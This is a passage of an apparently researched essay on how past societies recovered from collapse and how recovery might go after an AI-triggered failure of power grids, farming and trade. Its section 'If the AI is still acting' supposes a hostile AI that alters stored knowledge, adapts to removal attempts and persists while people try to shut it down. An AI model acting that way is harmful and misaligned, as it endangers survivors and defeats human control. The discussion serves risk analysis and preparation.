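Greece eventually regained writing, but not its old script or the palace administration that had used it. Palace scribes had written with about 90 syllable signs, almost entirely for accounts, and nobody needed the script once the palaces had gone. When Greeks began to write again, in about the eighth century BCE, they adapted the Phoenician alphabet and used it for poetry as well as business.

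Cline estimates that the region's whole trading network took about four centuries to revive after the collapse, though some places reconnected much sooner. By the tenth century BCE, people at Lefkandi, on the Greek island of Euboea, were burying their dead with imports from the Near East.

According to Science News, the resilient societies in Cline's account had backup plans for emergencies, strong defences, dependable water and contented workers. Cline gives similar advice for today and admits that others would probably give it without having studied the Bronze Age. The list is weaker as an explanation of who recovered, because Cline drew it up knowing the result. Egypt declined even though it had the Nile and an army that defeated the Sea Peoples. Raiders burned Ugarit, a busy trading port much like the Phoenician city of Tyre, so Tyre may have prospered partly through luck.

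### The western Roman Empire

The last Roman emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476 CE, when Germanic kings already ruled much of the west. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* (Jones, 2021) compiles estimates of population, city size and literacy for the centuries on either side. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of mining. Smelting lead and silver ore put lead into the air, and some of it settled on peat bogs, which preserved it in layers. The second study compared the lead in 19 bogs with about 7,000 ore samples from across Europe and the Mediterranean. Its index is the average number of ore sources that match each peat sample, so it roughly indicates whether mining grew or shrank but not how many tonnes miners produced.

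| Measure | Roman level | Lowest level | Later level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in Europe | 36 million (200 CE) | 26 million (600) | 36 million (1000) |
| Largest city in Europe and the Near East | 1 million (200) | 125,000 (700) | 250,000 (1200) |
| Literacy index | 4.29 (200) | 1.65 (600–900) | 3.60 (1200) |
| Lead and silver mining index | 122 (50 BCE–250 CE) | 42 (500–1000) | 91 (1000–1300) |

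By these figures, population took about 800 years to return to its level of 200 CE, and literacy and the size of the largest city had still not recovered after 1,000 years. The population figure is partly misleading because it covers all of Europe, and much of the growth took place beyond the old Roman frontier. Jones describes a levelling in which the richest regions declined and the poorest advanced.

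The mining index had already fallen to 63 for the years 250 to 500, and emperors still ruled the west for most of that period. Much of the decline therefore came before the political collapse, so the collapse cannot have caused that part.

Buildings and pottery also show that production became simpler. A review that Jones quotes finds that after Rome fell, building in most of the west became much less ambitious, craftsmen less specialised and exchange more local. The change was sharpest in Britain, where the large potteries closed in the early fifth century and potters stopped using the wheel for almost 300 years. The decline at that time was milder in Italy and southern Gaul, where more Roman institutions survived under the new kings. Because poor households used pottery too, its decline shows that ordinary people lost access to well-made goods, though not that they ate worse.

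Recent work in northern England complicates the idea of a sudden drop. In *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025) measured the metal pollution in each layer of a core drilled from an old river channel, 500 metres from a Roman town that had been a centre of metalworking. After about 1100, the rises and falls in pollution match written records of mining, plague and war, which gives some confidence in the method for earlier centuries that left few documents.

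Pollution from ironworking fell only slightly in the early to mid fifth century, after Roman withdrawal around 410, and then rose until the middle of the sixth. This suggests that the withdrawal did not end the local economy, since that should have made pollution fall steeply soon afterwards. Pollution did fall sharply in the second half of the sixth century, perhaps because of plague, but production recovered in the early seventh. By around 900, iron pollution was more than double its later medieval level.

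The dates before 1100 are imprecise, so only changes over several decades are reliable. One town also cannot represent all of Britain. Loveluck and colleagues suggest that "islands" of metalworkers survived, which could be true even though potteries closed elsewhere and the European average fell. The end of Roman government and the end of skilled production could therefore be more than a century apart in the same place.

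### The Maya lowlands and other aftermaths in the Americas

According to a study quoted in *The human experience of social transformation* (Hegmon and Peeples, 2018), the population of the central Maya lowlands fell by nearly 90 per cent and stayed low for well over a thousand years. People never returned to great cities such as Tikal, so by that measure the region never recovered.

Recovery looks different by other measures. Maya sculptors carved the last known monument with a full date in the old royal calendar in 909 CE, but scribes were still writing books when the Spanish arrived six centuries later. The city of Mayapán dominated much of northern Yucatán from about 1200 to the mid-fifteenth century. A Maya kingdom on an island in Lake Petén Itzá, in the lowlands, stayed independent until 1697, and several million people speak Mayan languages today. Middleton, in *Do civilisations collapse?*,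 calls the idea of an apocalyptic end "good television but bad archaeology". That is fair to the Maya as a people, but the centre of their old world did largely empty.

When a city empties, its people may have moved away rather than died. Monte Albán, a hilltop city in southern Mexico, shrank in the ninth century after more than a thousand years as the leading settlement of its valley. *Navigating polycrisis* notes that several nearby towns grew as it declined, including some in the driest parts of the valley, so drought alone did not drive people out. Elite houses had been getting larger compared with ordinary ones, and many residents may have left to get away from rulers who were taking more.

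Sharratt warned that too much emphasis on continuity can also hide what people created after a collapse. Tiwanaku, a state centred near Lake Titicaca in the Andes, broke up around 1000 CE. Radiocarbon dates from houses, public buildings and graves in southern Peru show that communities with Tiwanaku traditions lasted there until the mid-fourteenth century. They kept their way of life for over three centuries without rebuilding the state. This could count as a slow recovery or as a successful life without a state, depending on whether one thinks they wanted the state back.

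### Recovery from 154 population downturns

Famous cases cannot show how long recovery usually took. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) looked for a general pattern in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over the past 30,000 years.

The researchers used radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population. More people light more fires and leave more bones and seeds, so a period with many dated finds probably had more people than one with few. They added up the dates in each region to make a curve, pooling dates of similar age from the same site so that a heavily excavated village would not count too much. They then calculated how the curve would look if population had grown steadily. They defined a downturn as any period of more than ten years in which the real curve fell below the expected range.

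For each of the 154 downturns they calculated two scores from the height of the curve at the start (b), at its lowest (x) and at the end (e):

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (b + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose the curve starts at 100, falls to 60 and ends at 90. Resistance is 1 − 80/140, or about 0.43, and resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.6. Resistance would be 1 if the population lost nothing, and resilience would be 1 if it returned exactly to its old level.

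The typical downturn lasted 98 years. About three in ten ended within 50 years, but 29 lasted more than 500. About a third reduced the population curve by more than half. The median resilience score was 0.64, and about 40 per cent of downturns ended with population at 90 per cent or more of its earlier level. Whether the cause was climate, social change or a mixture of the two made no clear difference to the depth of the decline or the recovery, although 65 of the downturns had no identified cause.

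Riris and colleagues found that populations with frequent downturns resisted later ones better and recovered more fully. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than most other groups. The researchers suggest that survivors learned from each crisis, shared what they knew and built things that helped in the next one, but they call this speculation.

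Part of the result may come from how the study defines frequency, which is a downturn's place in its region's sequence divided by the downturn's length. A region's fourth downturn therefore counts as 80 per thousand years if it lasts 50 years, but only 10 if it lasts 400. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so they would tend to score well for resistance even if nobody had learned anything. A better test would count only earlier downturns and ignore the length of the current one.

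The resilience score measures distance from the old level in either direction, so a population that ended at 110 in the example would score 0.6, the same as one that ended at 90. In Korea, the Caribbean islands and central China, 11 downturns scored below zero because the population had grown so far past its old level. The researchers treat those cases as fast recoveries.

General patterns can also hide large local differences. About 7,300 years ago, a huge eruption struck southern Japan. *Divergent demographic responses to the Kikai-Akahoya volcanic catastrophe in mid-Holocene Japan* finds that southern and central Kyushu, the island closest to the eruption, lost much of their population and in some places their culture, while responses varied elsewhere in Japan. Northern and southern Kyushu were already on different paths before the eruption.

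### Whether frequent crises made states recover better

A state's collapse doesn't always coincide with a fall in population. When the Western Zhou kings lost power, most of their subjects carried on, and a curve of radiocarbon dates would probably show no decline. In parts of the Ottoman Empire, famine, revolt and disease killed or drove away half the people or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the government suppressed the revolts and survived. *Navigating polycrisis* attributes the government's survival to its water systems and its ability to get supplies to people in need.

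Many of the 16 regions also had no states for most of the study period. Riris and colleagues say that their method does not isolate the effects of political organisation, and that the loss of writing or the end of monument building would need separate study.

Ancient Egypt is the best case for extending this finding. Its central government broke down after the death of Pepi II and on two later occasions, and each time new rulers eventually reunited the country. They had the same river and farmland and a long tradition of kingship to build on, so experience of earlier breakdowns may not explain the recoveries.

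In other cases, experience with earlier disasters did not protect a society. Under the Qing, the last dynasty of imperial China, state granaries relieved famines successfully in the eighteenth century. Droughts and floods were similar in the nineteenth century, but officials had let the granaries decay despite that experience, and the country slid into civil war. The Pueblo societies that Scheffer and colleagues studied, which were not states, went through repeated slumps in building, and farmers left the region altogether after the last one.

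Adapting to one danger can make a society more vulnerable to another. The Norse settlers of Greenland coped with poor farming by eating more food from the sea. According to Riris and colleagues, this protected them from failed crops but left them more exposed when the North Atlantic cooled for a long period.

Few of the more than 150 crises in *Navigating polycrisis* led to useful reforms. Rulers more often defended the existing system and their own privileges. The paper's examples of improvement include the end of slavery in the United States after the Civil War and better protection for British factory workers after the protests of the 1830s and 1840s. *Navigating polycrisis* counts the kinds of damage each crisis did, not the years recovery took, so its results can't confirm or refute the pattern that Riris and colleagues found.

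The evidence suggests that states which kept their granaries, waterworks and supply systems working often survived shocks that brought down others, but surviving one crisis did not guarantee that they would survive the next.

### Whether ordinary people were better off

A farmer who no longer had to supply a palace with food might have welcomed its fall. Kemp thinks many people were healthier after their rulers lost power. Whether this is right depends on how much the rulers had taken and how much protection they had given in return.

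Average income is a poor guide to how most people fared after a collapse. Jones reports very uncertain estimates that average income in the Roman world fell from 1.81 times what a person needed to survive in 150 CE to 1.15 times in 700. The same fall could occur in a group of nine farmers with incomes of 1.1 and one landowner with an income of 8.2. If the landowner's income drops to 1.6 and the farmers' incomes stay the same, the average falls from 1.81 to 1.15, although nine of the ten people have lost nothing. Jones writes that inequality declined after Rome, mostly because the rich lost rather than because the poor gained.

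Hegmon and Peeples directly examined how people fared during 18 major changes in the south-western United States and on the islands of the North Atlantic. With colleagues who knew the sites, they scored each change from 0 to 1 for different kinds of harm. Institutions largely broke down in six of the 18. The table counts the cases that scored 0.75 or more.

| What got worse | Institutions broke down (6 cases) | Institutions mostly survived (12 cases) |
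|---|---|---|
| Communities broke up | 6 | 2 |
| People had less food | 3 | 3 |
| Some people gained more power over others | 3 | 2 |
| Violence increased | 2 | 2 |

Breakdown usually made life less secure, and in half the cases it left people less equal, which counts against the idea that collapse frees everyone. Its strongest link was with communities breaking up, which is also the least surprising because a community is partly made of its institutions. The scores are based on expert judgement, and none of these societies had a state like Rome's for people to escape.

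Skeletons offer more direct evidence, because adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood. In *Stature in archaeological samples from central Italy* (2008), Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi compared about a thousand skeletons and found that people in Roman times were shorter on average than people before or after. Afterwards, disease may have spread less in smaller towns, and a smaller population may have had more land and meat per person. The Black Death similarly raised wages for some workers because it left fewer of them.

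Height depends on more than diet, however. Taller people may have moved into Italy from the north. If the weakest children died during hard times, the survivors might also have been taller on average as adults.

Marks of illness on bones are just as hard to interpret. They take time to form, so a person who died quickly of an infection may have a clean skeleton, while one who fell ill and recovered has a damaged one. More damaged bones can mean that more people were sick or that more of the sick survived. Chemical tests on bone can show whether people ate more fish, meat or maize, but not whether they had enough to eat.

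Injuries provide clearer evidence. In *Violence after Imperial Collapse* (2008), Tiffiny Tung examined skulls from the former capital of the Wari Empire in highland Peru and found far more head wounds after the empire fell, around 1000 CE, than under its rule. The Wari rulers may have taken a lot from these people, but they had also kept order, and nobody took over that role after the empire fell.

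Many of the taller Italians were also born generations after the western empire ended, so we can learn little from their bones about the people who lived through its fall.

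## Whether recovery would be harder or easier today

When the Mycenaean palaces fell, most people around them grew their own food and could continue to, whereas most people in a rich country today could not feed themselves this way. But people today have books, steel and a knowledge of germs, which no Bronze Age farmer had. Writers disagree about which differences would matter more after a collapse.

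### What pessimists and optimists expect

In an essay for Aeon, Kemp accepts that many past collapses were slow and that some helped ordinary people, but he expects the next one to be worse. People now depend on the state's infrastructure, and few have the skills to live without it. Even the knowledge of how a zip works belongs to groups and institutions more than to individuals. Nuclear weapons could outlast the governments that guard them, and closely connected systems are more likely to fail together. His later book, *Goliath's Curse*, argues that a collapse of today's global society would probably last a long time.

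Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding technology, also worries about fuel. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that people have already used up the oil that was easy to reach. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, is less pessimistic than Kemp. Commenting on a video by A Happier World, he said a collapse without recovery was unlikely but could not be ruled out. He is more concerned that a recovered world might have worse political systems than ours.

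The video summarises the philosopher William MacAskill's optimistic case. Even if 99 per cent of people died, 80 million would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BCE. The survivors would have machines to copy and libraries to read, and would probably include some engineers and chemists. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), the researcher Luisa Rodriguez described several disasters she had considered, the worst of which would have killed 99.99 per cent of people and left 800,000. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021) reports her view that disasters usually spare some regions and that as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population.

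These arguments are mainly about extinction, and avoiding extinction is much easier than restoring electricity or government. If 80 million people survived, their population would take about 460 years to reach 8 billion at a growth rate of 1 per cent a year. But an AI-triggered loss of electricity need not cause deaths on that scale. The number of survivors would depend largely on the next few harvests.

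### Farming without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated what farmers would harvest if power grids failed worldwide and factories stopped making farm supplies. A coordinated cyberattack is one of the causes they consider. They studied wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which provide 57 per cent of the calories people eat, and divided the disaster into two phases:

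- **The first year.** Electric pumps stop, so many fields lose their irrigation. Tractors keep working, because stocks hold about 147 million tonnes of diesel and farms use the equivalent of 111 million tonnes of oil a year. Supplies of fertiliser and pesticide fall by about 90 per cent. People slaughter most livestock for food, which leaves less manure.
- **Later years.** Fuel, fertiliser and pesticides have run out. Cattle pull the ploughs, one animal for every five hectares, and their manure provides about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. Farmers today apply roughly 70 kilograms per hectare in fertiliser, on average.

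To predict yields, the team compared places that now use different amounts of these supplies. Their equation has the form

ln(expected yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where each x is something that affects the crop, such as nitrogen, irrigation, machinery or climate, and each b measures its effect. Because the equation uses logarithms, losses multiply. If a field loses 40 per cent of its yield without irrigation and 20 per cent without machinery, it keeps 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, without either.

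| Crop | Average loss in the first year | Average loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Africa loses about 26 per cent of its yield and Asia about 32 per cent, and these losses differ little between the phases. Europe and South America lose about 25 per cent at first and 44 per cent later. North America and Oceania do worst, losing about 30 per cent at first and 48 per cent later. Parts of central Europe could lose 75 per cent.

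The real losses would probably be larger than the model predicts. Farmers who use few supplies today have suitable seeds, tools and experience, while a farmer in Iowa who lost his tractor would have to find an ox and learn to plough with it. The model also probably understates the loss of rice, because it predicts, implausibly, that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides. An earlier study that Moersdorf and colleagues cite estimated the overall fall in yields at 60 per cent.

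Even so, a fall of 45 per cent would not necessarily starve 45 per cent of people. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat only about 55 per cent of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat 36 per cent, and the rest goes to biofuel and other industrial uses. If people ate everything left after a 45 per cent loss, they would get about as many calories from crops as they do now, though they would lose most of their meat and milk.

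*Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes feeding less grain to animals, wasting less food and planting many more beans and other legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil. It estimates that these measures, along with more farmland and fishing from sailing ships, could feed everyone several times over. This estimate covers what is physically possible, but a government without its normal means of transport and communication would still have to get the grain from farms to cities before people starved.

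Seeds may be a smaller problem than they seem. Kai Voss-Fels and colleagues (2019) grew 191 wheat varieties from the previous half-century and found that newer ones outperformed older ones even with little fertiliser or pesticide. Farmers can also save wheat seed for the next year. Maize is a bigger problem because most of the crop comes from hybrid seed that companies produce each year, and seed saved from that crop yields less.

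### What would happen to food imports

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) uses the same yield estimates to study trade. Its model assumes that if a country's yield falls by 30 per cent, all its exports do too. Most countries then lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. Every importer suffers because the leading exporters rely on fertiliser and machinery. Russia uses less of both and would overtake the United States and Canada as a wheat exporter.

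The assumption that countries would keep exporting the same share of their harvest is optimistic. Suppose a country harvests 100 units of grain, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls to 60, in the model it exports 18 and keeps 42. A government with hungry voters might instead ban exports and keep all 60, which is still less than the country ate before, and importers would get nothing from it. Several governments restricted food exports in 2008 and 2022, when the shortages were far smaller.

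If AI helped to start a nuclear war, smoke could worsen the losses by blocking sunlight. Jehn and colleagues compared the loss of infrastructure with a war between India and Pakistan that would reduce wheat yields by a similar amount in the typical country. In the war scenario, most countries lost between half and all of their imports, mainly because the cold did the most damage in northern exporting countries.

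The two food studies share authors and data, so they do not independently confirm each other. Cuba and North Korea provide some evidence from real events, because both lost most of their cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser around 1990. Cubans more than doubled the number of working oxen and planted vegetables in the cities. Adults lost about 5 kilograms on average, but there was no mass starvation. In North Korea, at least several hundred thousand people died in a famine that floods made worse. Both governments survived. Cuba rationed food widely and later let farmers sell part of their crop, while North Korea's state rationing system broke down, so much of the difference came from how the governments distributed food. Both countries could still import some food, but after a worldwide failure there might be none to buy.

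### Rebuilding industry without cheap fuel

Dartnell and MacAskill disagree about coal. According to A Happier World, MacAskill fears that easily mined coal is disappearing quickly, and that 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialise without it. Dartnell told 80,000 Hours that plenty remains near the surface, especially in China and Russia.

The amount of coal left supports Dartnell's view for now. Britain mined about 15 million tonnes in 1800, when its industrial revolution was under way. The world now mines around 9 billion tonnes a year, which is 600 times as much, and known reserves would last more than a century at that rate. But survivors would need coal they could reach with simple tools and move without trains. Survivors in China might have such coal, but Britain has used up most of its shallow seams.

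Charcoal could replace some coal, as it already does in part of Brazil's steel industry. Smelting a tonne of iron requires about 0.7 tonnes of charcoal, made from roughly 2.8 tonnes of dry wood. A fast-growing plantation produces about 20 tonnes of wood per hectare a year, enough for 7 tonnes of iron. Making all 1.3 billion tonnes of new iron now produced each year this way would take some 180 million hectares, nearly the area of Mexico. A much smaller population could manage with far less land, particularly if it melted down old steel first.

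Electricity would be easier to produce than heat. A windmill can generate electricity by turning a magnet inside a coil of copper wire, and a medieval blacksmith could have built most of the parts. Solar panels need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, so Dartnell doubts that survivors could start with them. Existing panels would keep working for decades, though.

Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes Dartnell on whether people could rebuild an industrial society without any fossil fuels: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

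Ore depletion is a weaker reason for pessimism. Miners have dug up the richest copper deposits, but much of the roughly 700 million tonnes of copper they have produced is still in cables, pipes and motors. Dartnell argues that even a badly rusted skyscraper would still be a rich source of iron after 1,000 years.

### Whether books and old machines would be enough

The world has about 2.6 million libraries, so a single disaster is unlikely to destroy every account of how to purify water or build a generator. But Dartnell objects that libraries cover how industry works now and leave out the simpler stages that came before. For example, a manual on a modern chip factory would be of little use to someone without electricity.

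The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials. He smelted his own ore and made plastic, and the toaster worked for about 30 seconds. Thwaites could look up any fact he wanted, but he was one person doing the work of several industries. Long Now, a foundation that is collecting a library for rebuilding civilisation, cites his attempt as an example. Alexander Rose of Long Now makes the related point that a surviving aqueduct is worthless without a society to maintain it.

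Some knowledge is never written down. American weapons laboratories stopped making a secret material called Fogbank around 1990. When they needed it again about ten years later, they had few records of the process, and most of the staff who knew it had left. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the country had excellent laboratories and faced no emergency. Simple, life-saving knowledge would probably survive, as the optimists rightly argue, but the skills behind advanced manufacturing could disappear within a generation.

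### Weapons and reactors left without guards or power

Kemp's evidence about weapons comes from the end of the Soviet Union, which left 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Some scientists and material may have reached other countries. But nobody has exploded a stolen warhead, and by 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent theirs to Russia. The United States paid for much of the work to secure and remove the weapons. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no rich government able to do the same.

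The world also has more than 400 nuclear reactors, whose fuel needs cooling even after they shut down. American plants keep about a week's supply of diesel for their emergency generators. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup power, three reactors melted down and more than 100,000 people left their homes. A reactor that has been off for a week is easier to manage, because its fuel produces less than half a per cent of the heat it produces at full power, but crews must still keep water flowing over it for months or years. Several accidents could make farmland unusable and draw scarce engineers away from other repairs, but they would not stop recovery on other continents.

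### Where services might keep running

MacAskill's supporters often mention Hiroshima, where water pumps and some trains were running within days of the atomic bomb and the population recovered within a decade. The rest of Japan could send people and materials, just as France sent electricity to Spain after the Spanish blackout. The most important disagreement between the two camps is about whether any unaffected region would remain to send help.

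Nick King and Aled Jones (2021) looked for countries that might keep functioning through a global breakdown. They chose New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland, mainly for their food production, energy supplies and distance from large populations. New Zealand is a strong candidate because it produces far more food than its people eat and gets more than 80 per cent of its electricity from renewable sources. But it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its tractors and lorries run on imported fuel. The United Kingdom is a weaker choice because it imports about 40 per cent of its food.

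Distance protects an island from refugees and, with closed borders, from disease, but not from a cyberattack. Using different software may give more protection against that. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 barely affected China, where few organisations used the program. African farmers who use little fertiliser would also keep most of their harvest if fertiliser supplies failed, although many African cities depend on imported wheat. Some places would therefore probably keep working after an AI-triggered failure, but they might not have engineers and transformers to spare.

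### AI as an aid to recovery

AI could address Dartnell's complaint about libraries. A survivor could tell it which tools and materials they had and ask for the next step, instead of searching for a book written for those circumstances. Several companies publish models that anyone can download and run offline. A 400-watt solar panel with four hours of strong sun produces 1.6 kilowatt-hours, enough to run a small model on an 80-watt laptop for 20 hours. A server with eight advanced chips draws about 10 kilowatts and would need around 150 such panels, plus batteries, to run all day.

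Small models make more mistakes than the best ones, and a wrong instruction about medicine or high voltage could kill someone who had no way to check it. The laptops would also wear out, and they would be hard to replace because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company produces. AI would therefore help most in the first few years, though people could make the benefit last longer by using that time to print its most useful answers and train one another.

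Where electricity and networks still worked, AI could also find faults, rewrite damaged software and plan repairs. Suppose restoring a grid takes 100 days, with 30 days for diagnosis, software work and planning, and 70 for physical work. If AI did the first part ten times faster, restoration would still take 73 days. If crews had to wait a year or more for new transformers, faster planning would save only a small share of the time.

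### Skills people lose by relying on AI

Everyday use of AI could reduce the number of people able to work without it, even before any disaster. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations. A few months later, they found them in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without AI. The doctors were also doing many more examinations by then, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

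Other studies suggest that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had AI help scored 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without it. Participants who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who just let it write the code.

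How the AI is designed also matters. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 1,000 Turkish school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice, but when they later took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than other pupils. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

None of these studies followed people for years or tested anyone who runs a power grid. For grids, retirement may be a bigger danger than forgetting. If 5 per cent of a utility's operators retire each year and their replacements never learn to work by hand, only 60 per cent of the staff will have that skill after ten years and 36 per cent after twenty. The grid could run perfectly throughout, so managers would have no warning of the loss before they needed the skill.

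### If the AI is still acting

So far the trigger has been something that ends, such as a faulty update or an attack that stops. Most of the optimists' arguments would change if the trigger were a hostile or uncontrolled AI that kept acting.

| What survivors have | If the trigger has ended | If a hostile AI is still acting |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of knowledge | Paper and digital copies both help | The AI may alter any copy it can reach |
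| Regions that still work | They can send food and engineers | They may be the next targets |
| Surviving machines | People can repair and restart them | People must keep them off shared networks |
| Many people | They can divide the work | They may not know which messages are real |

Ordinary malicious software can already remain on computers after the attack it was written for has ended. The Conficker worm began spreading between computers in 2008, and in 2016 staff found it on a computer at a German nuclear plant, where it did no damage. Conficker followed fixed instructions, whereas a capable AI could change its methods as people tried to remove it. The whole recovery would then be like the earlier example, in which repair crews never catch up with an attacker.

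Such an AI would be limited by the same shortage of chips and power that would limit AI's help with recovery. Survivors could cut off its power by keeping data centres switched off, but they might not know where every copy was running, and they would lose whatever help other AI systems could give. Restarting the grid could also bring the hostile AI back online. Sienicki and Sienicki treat controlling an AI and recovering from a catastrophe as separate tasks, but point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. If the AI had disabled those institutions, people would have to recover without the means to control it.

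Nobody has shown that an AI system could last for years while people tried to remove it and nobody maintained its hardware. This possibility therefore seems less likely than a long power failure, but past recoveries offer little reassurance about it.

### What preparation would cost

Most preparations for a long power failure are ordinary engineering and storage, and each has a cost or drawback.

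| Measure | How it helps | Main cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Manual controls and regular practice | Staff can run equipment without software | Staff time, and upkeep of older controls |
| Local food stocks | People can eat while crews restore deliveries | Storage and replacement of old food |
| Spare transformers | Repairs take days or weeks instead of years | Several million dollars each, in many designs |
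| Grids that can split into sections | Some places keep their power | Extra generators and switches |
| Printed manuals and offline AI models | Knowledge survives a network failure | Regular updates, and worn-out computers |
| Farming with fewer bought supplies | Harvests fall less without industry | More land or labour in normal years |

A city could stockpile food fairly cheaply, but doing so for the whole world would be expensive. One person could live for three months on about 60 kilograms of grain, which costs around $15 at $250 a tonne, excluding storage. A year's supply for everyone would take nearly 2 billion tonnes, about two-thirds of the world's annual cereal harvest. Buying that much quickly would raise prices and leave poor people hungry. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that existing reserves would last four to seven months. Grain meant for livestock is another reserve, which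 is why Jehn and colleagues advise against giving up animal farming altogether.

Agreements to keep exporting during a shortage would be easy to sign, but governments might break them when their own people were short of food.

Spare transformers are most useful if they fit many sites. In 2012 American engineers moved three specially designed spares by road from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. A utility would spend far more if it bought a separate spare for each of its custom designs.

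A modular grid gives up some of the savings from sharing. If five towns each need 10 megawatts of backup and only one is likely to need it at a time, they can share a single 10-megawatt generator if they are connected, but need five if they are separate. The better design connects them in normal times and lets them separate in an emergency. A small grid in Sendai, Japan, did this after the 2011 earthquake and kept a hospital supplied while the surrounding area had no power.

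MacAskill has also suggested buying a coal mine to keep its coal in the ground, which would reduce carbon emissions now and leave fuel for survivors of a collapse. *Should we buy coal mines?* looks mainly at the United States and Australia, because the legal and political obstacles seemed greater elsewhere. Because so much coal is still near the surface, buying mines is a less urgent preparation than buying transformers.

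Dartnell doubts that people will change how they live to prepare for such a remote danger, but utilities can practise manual operation without the public having to do anything. If a utility's 500 operators each spent five days a year on it, that would take 2,500 working days, about what 11 full-time employees work in a year. The training would also be useful after a storm or a bad update, and it is one of the few measures that would still help if an AI were attacking the control software.
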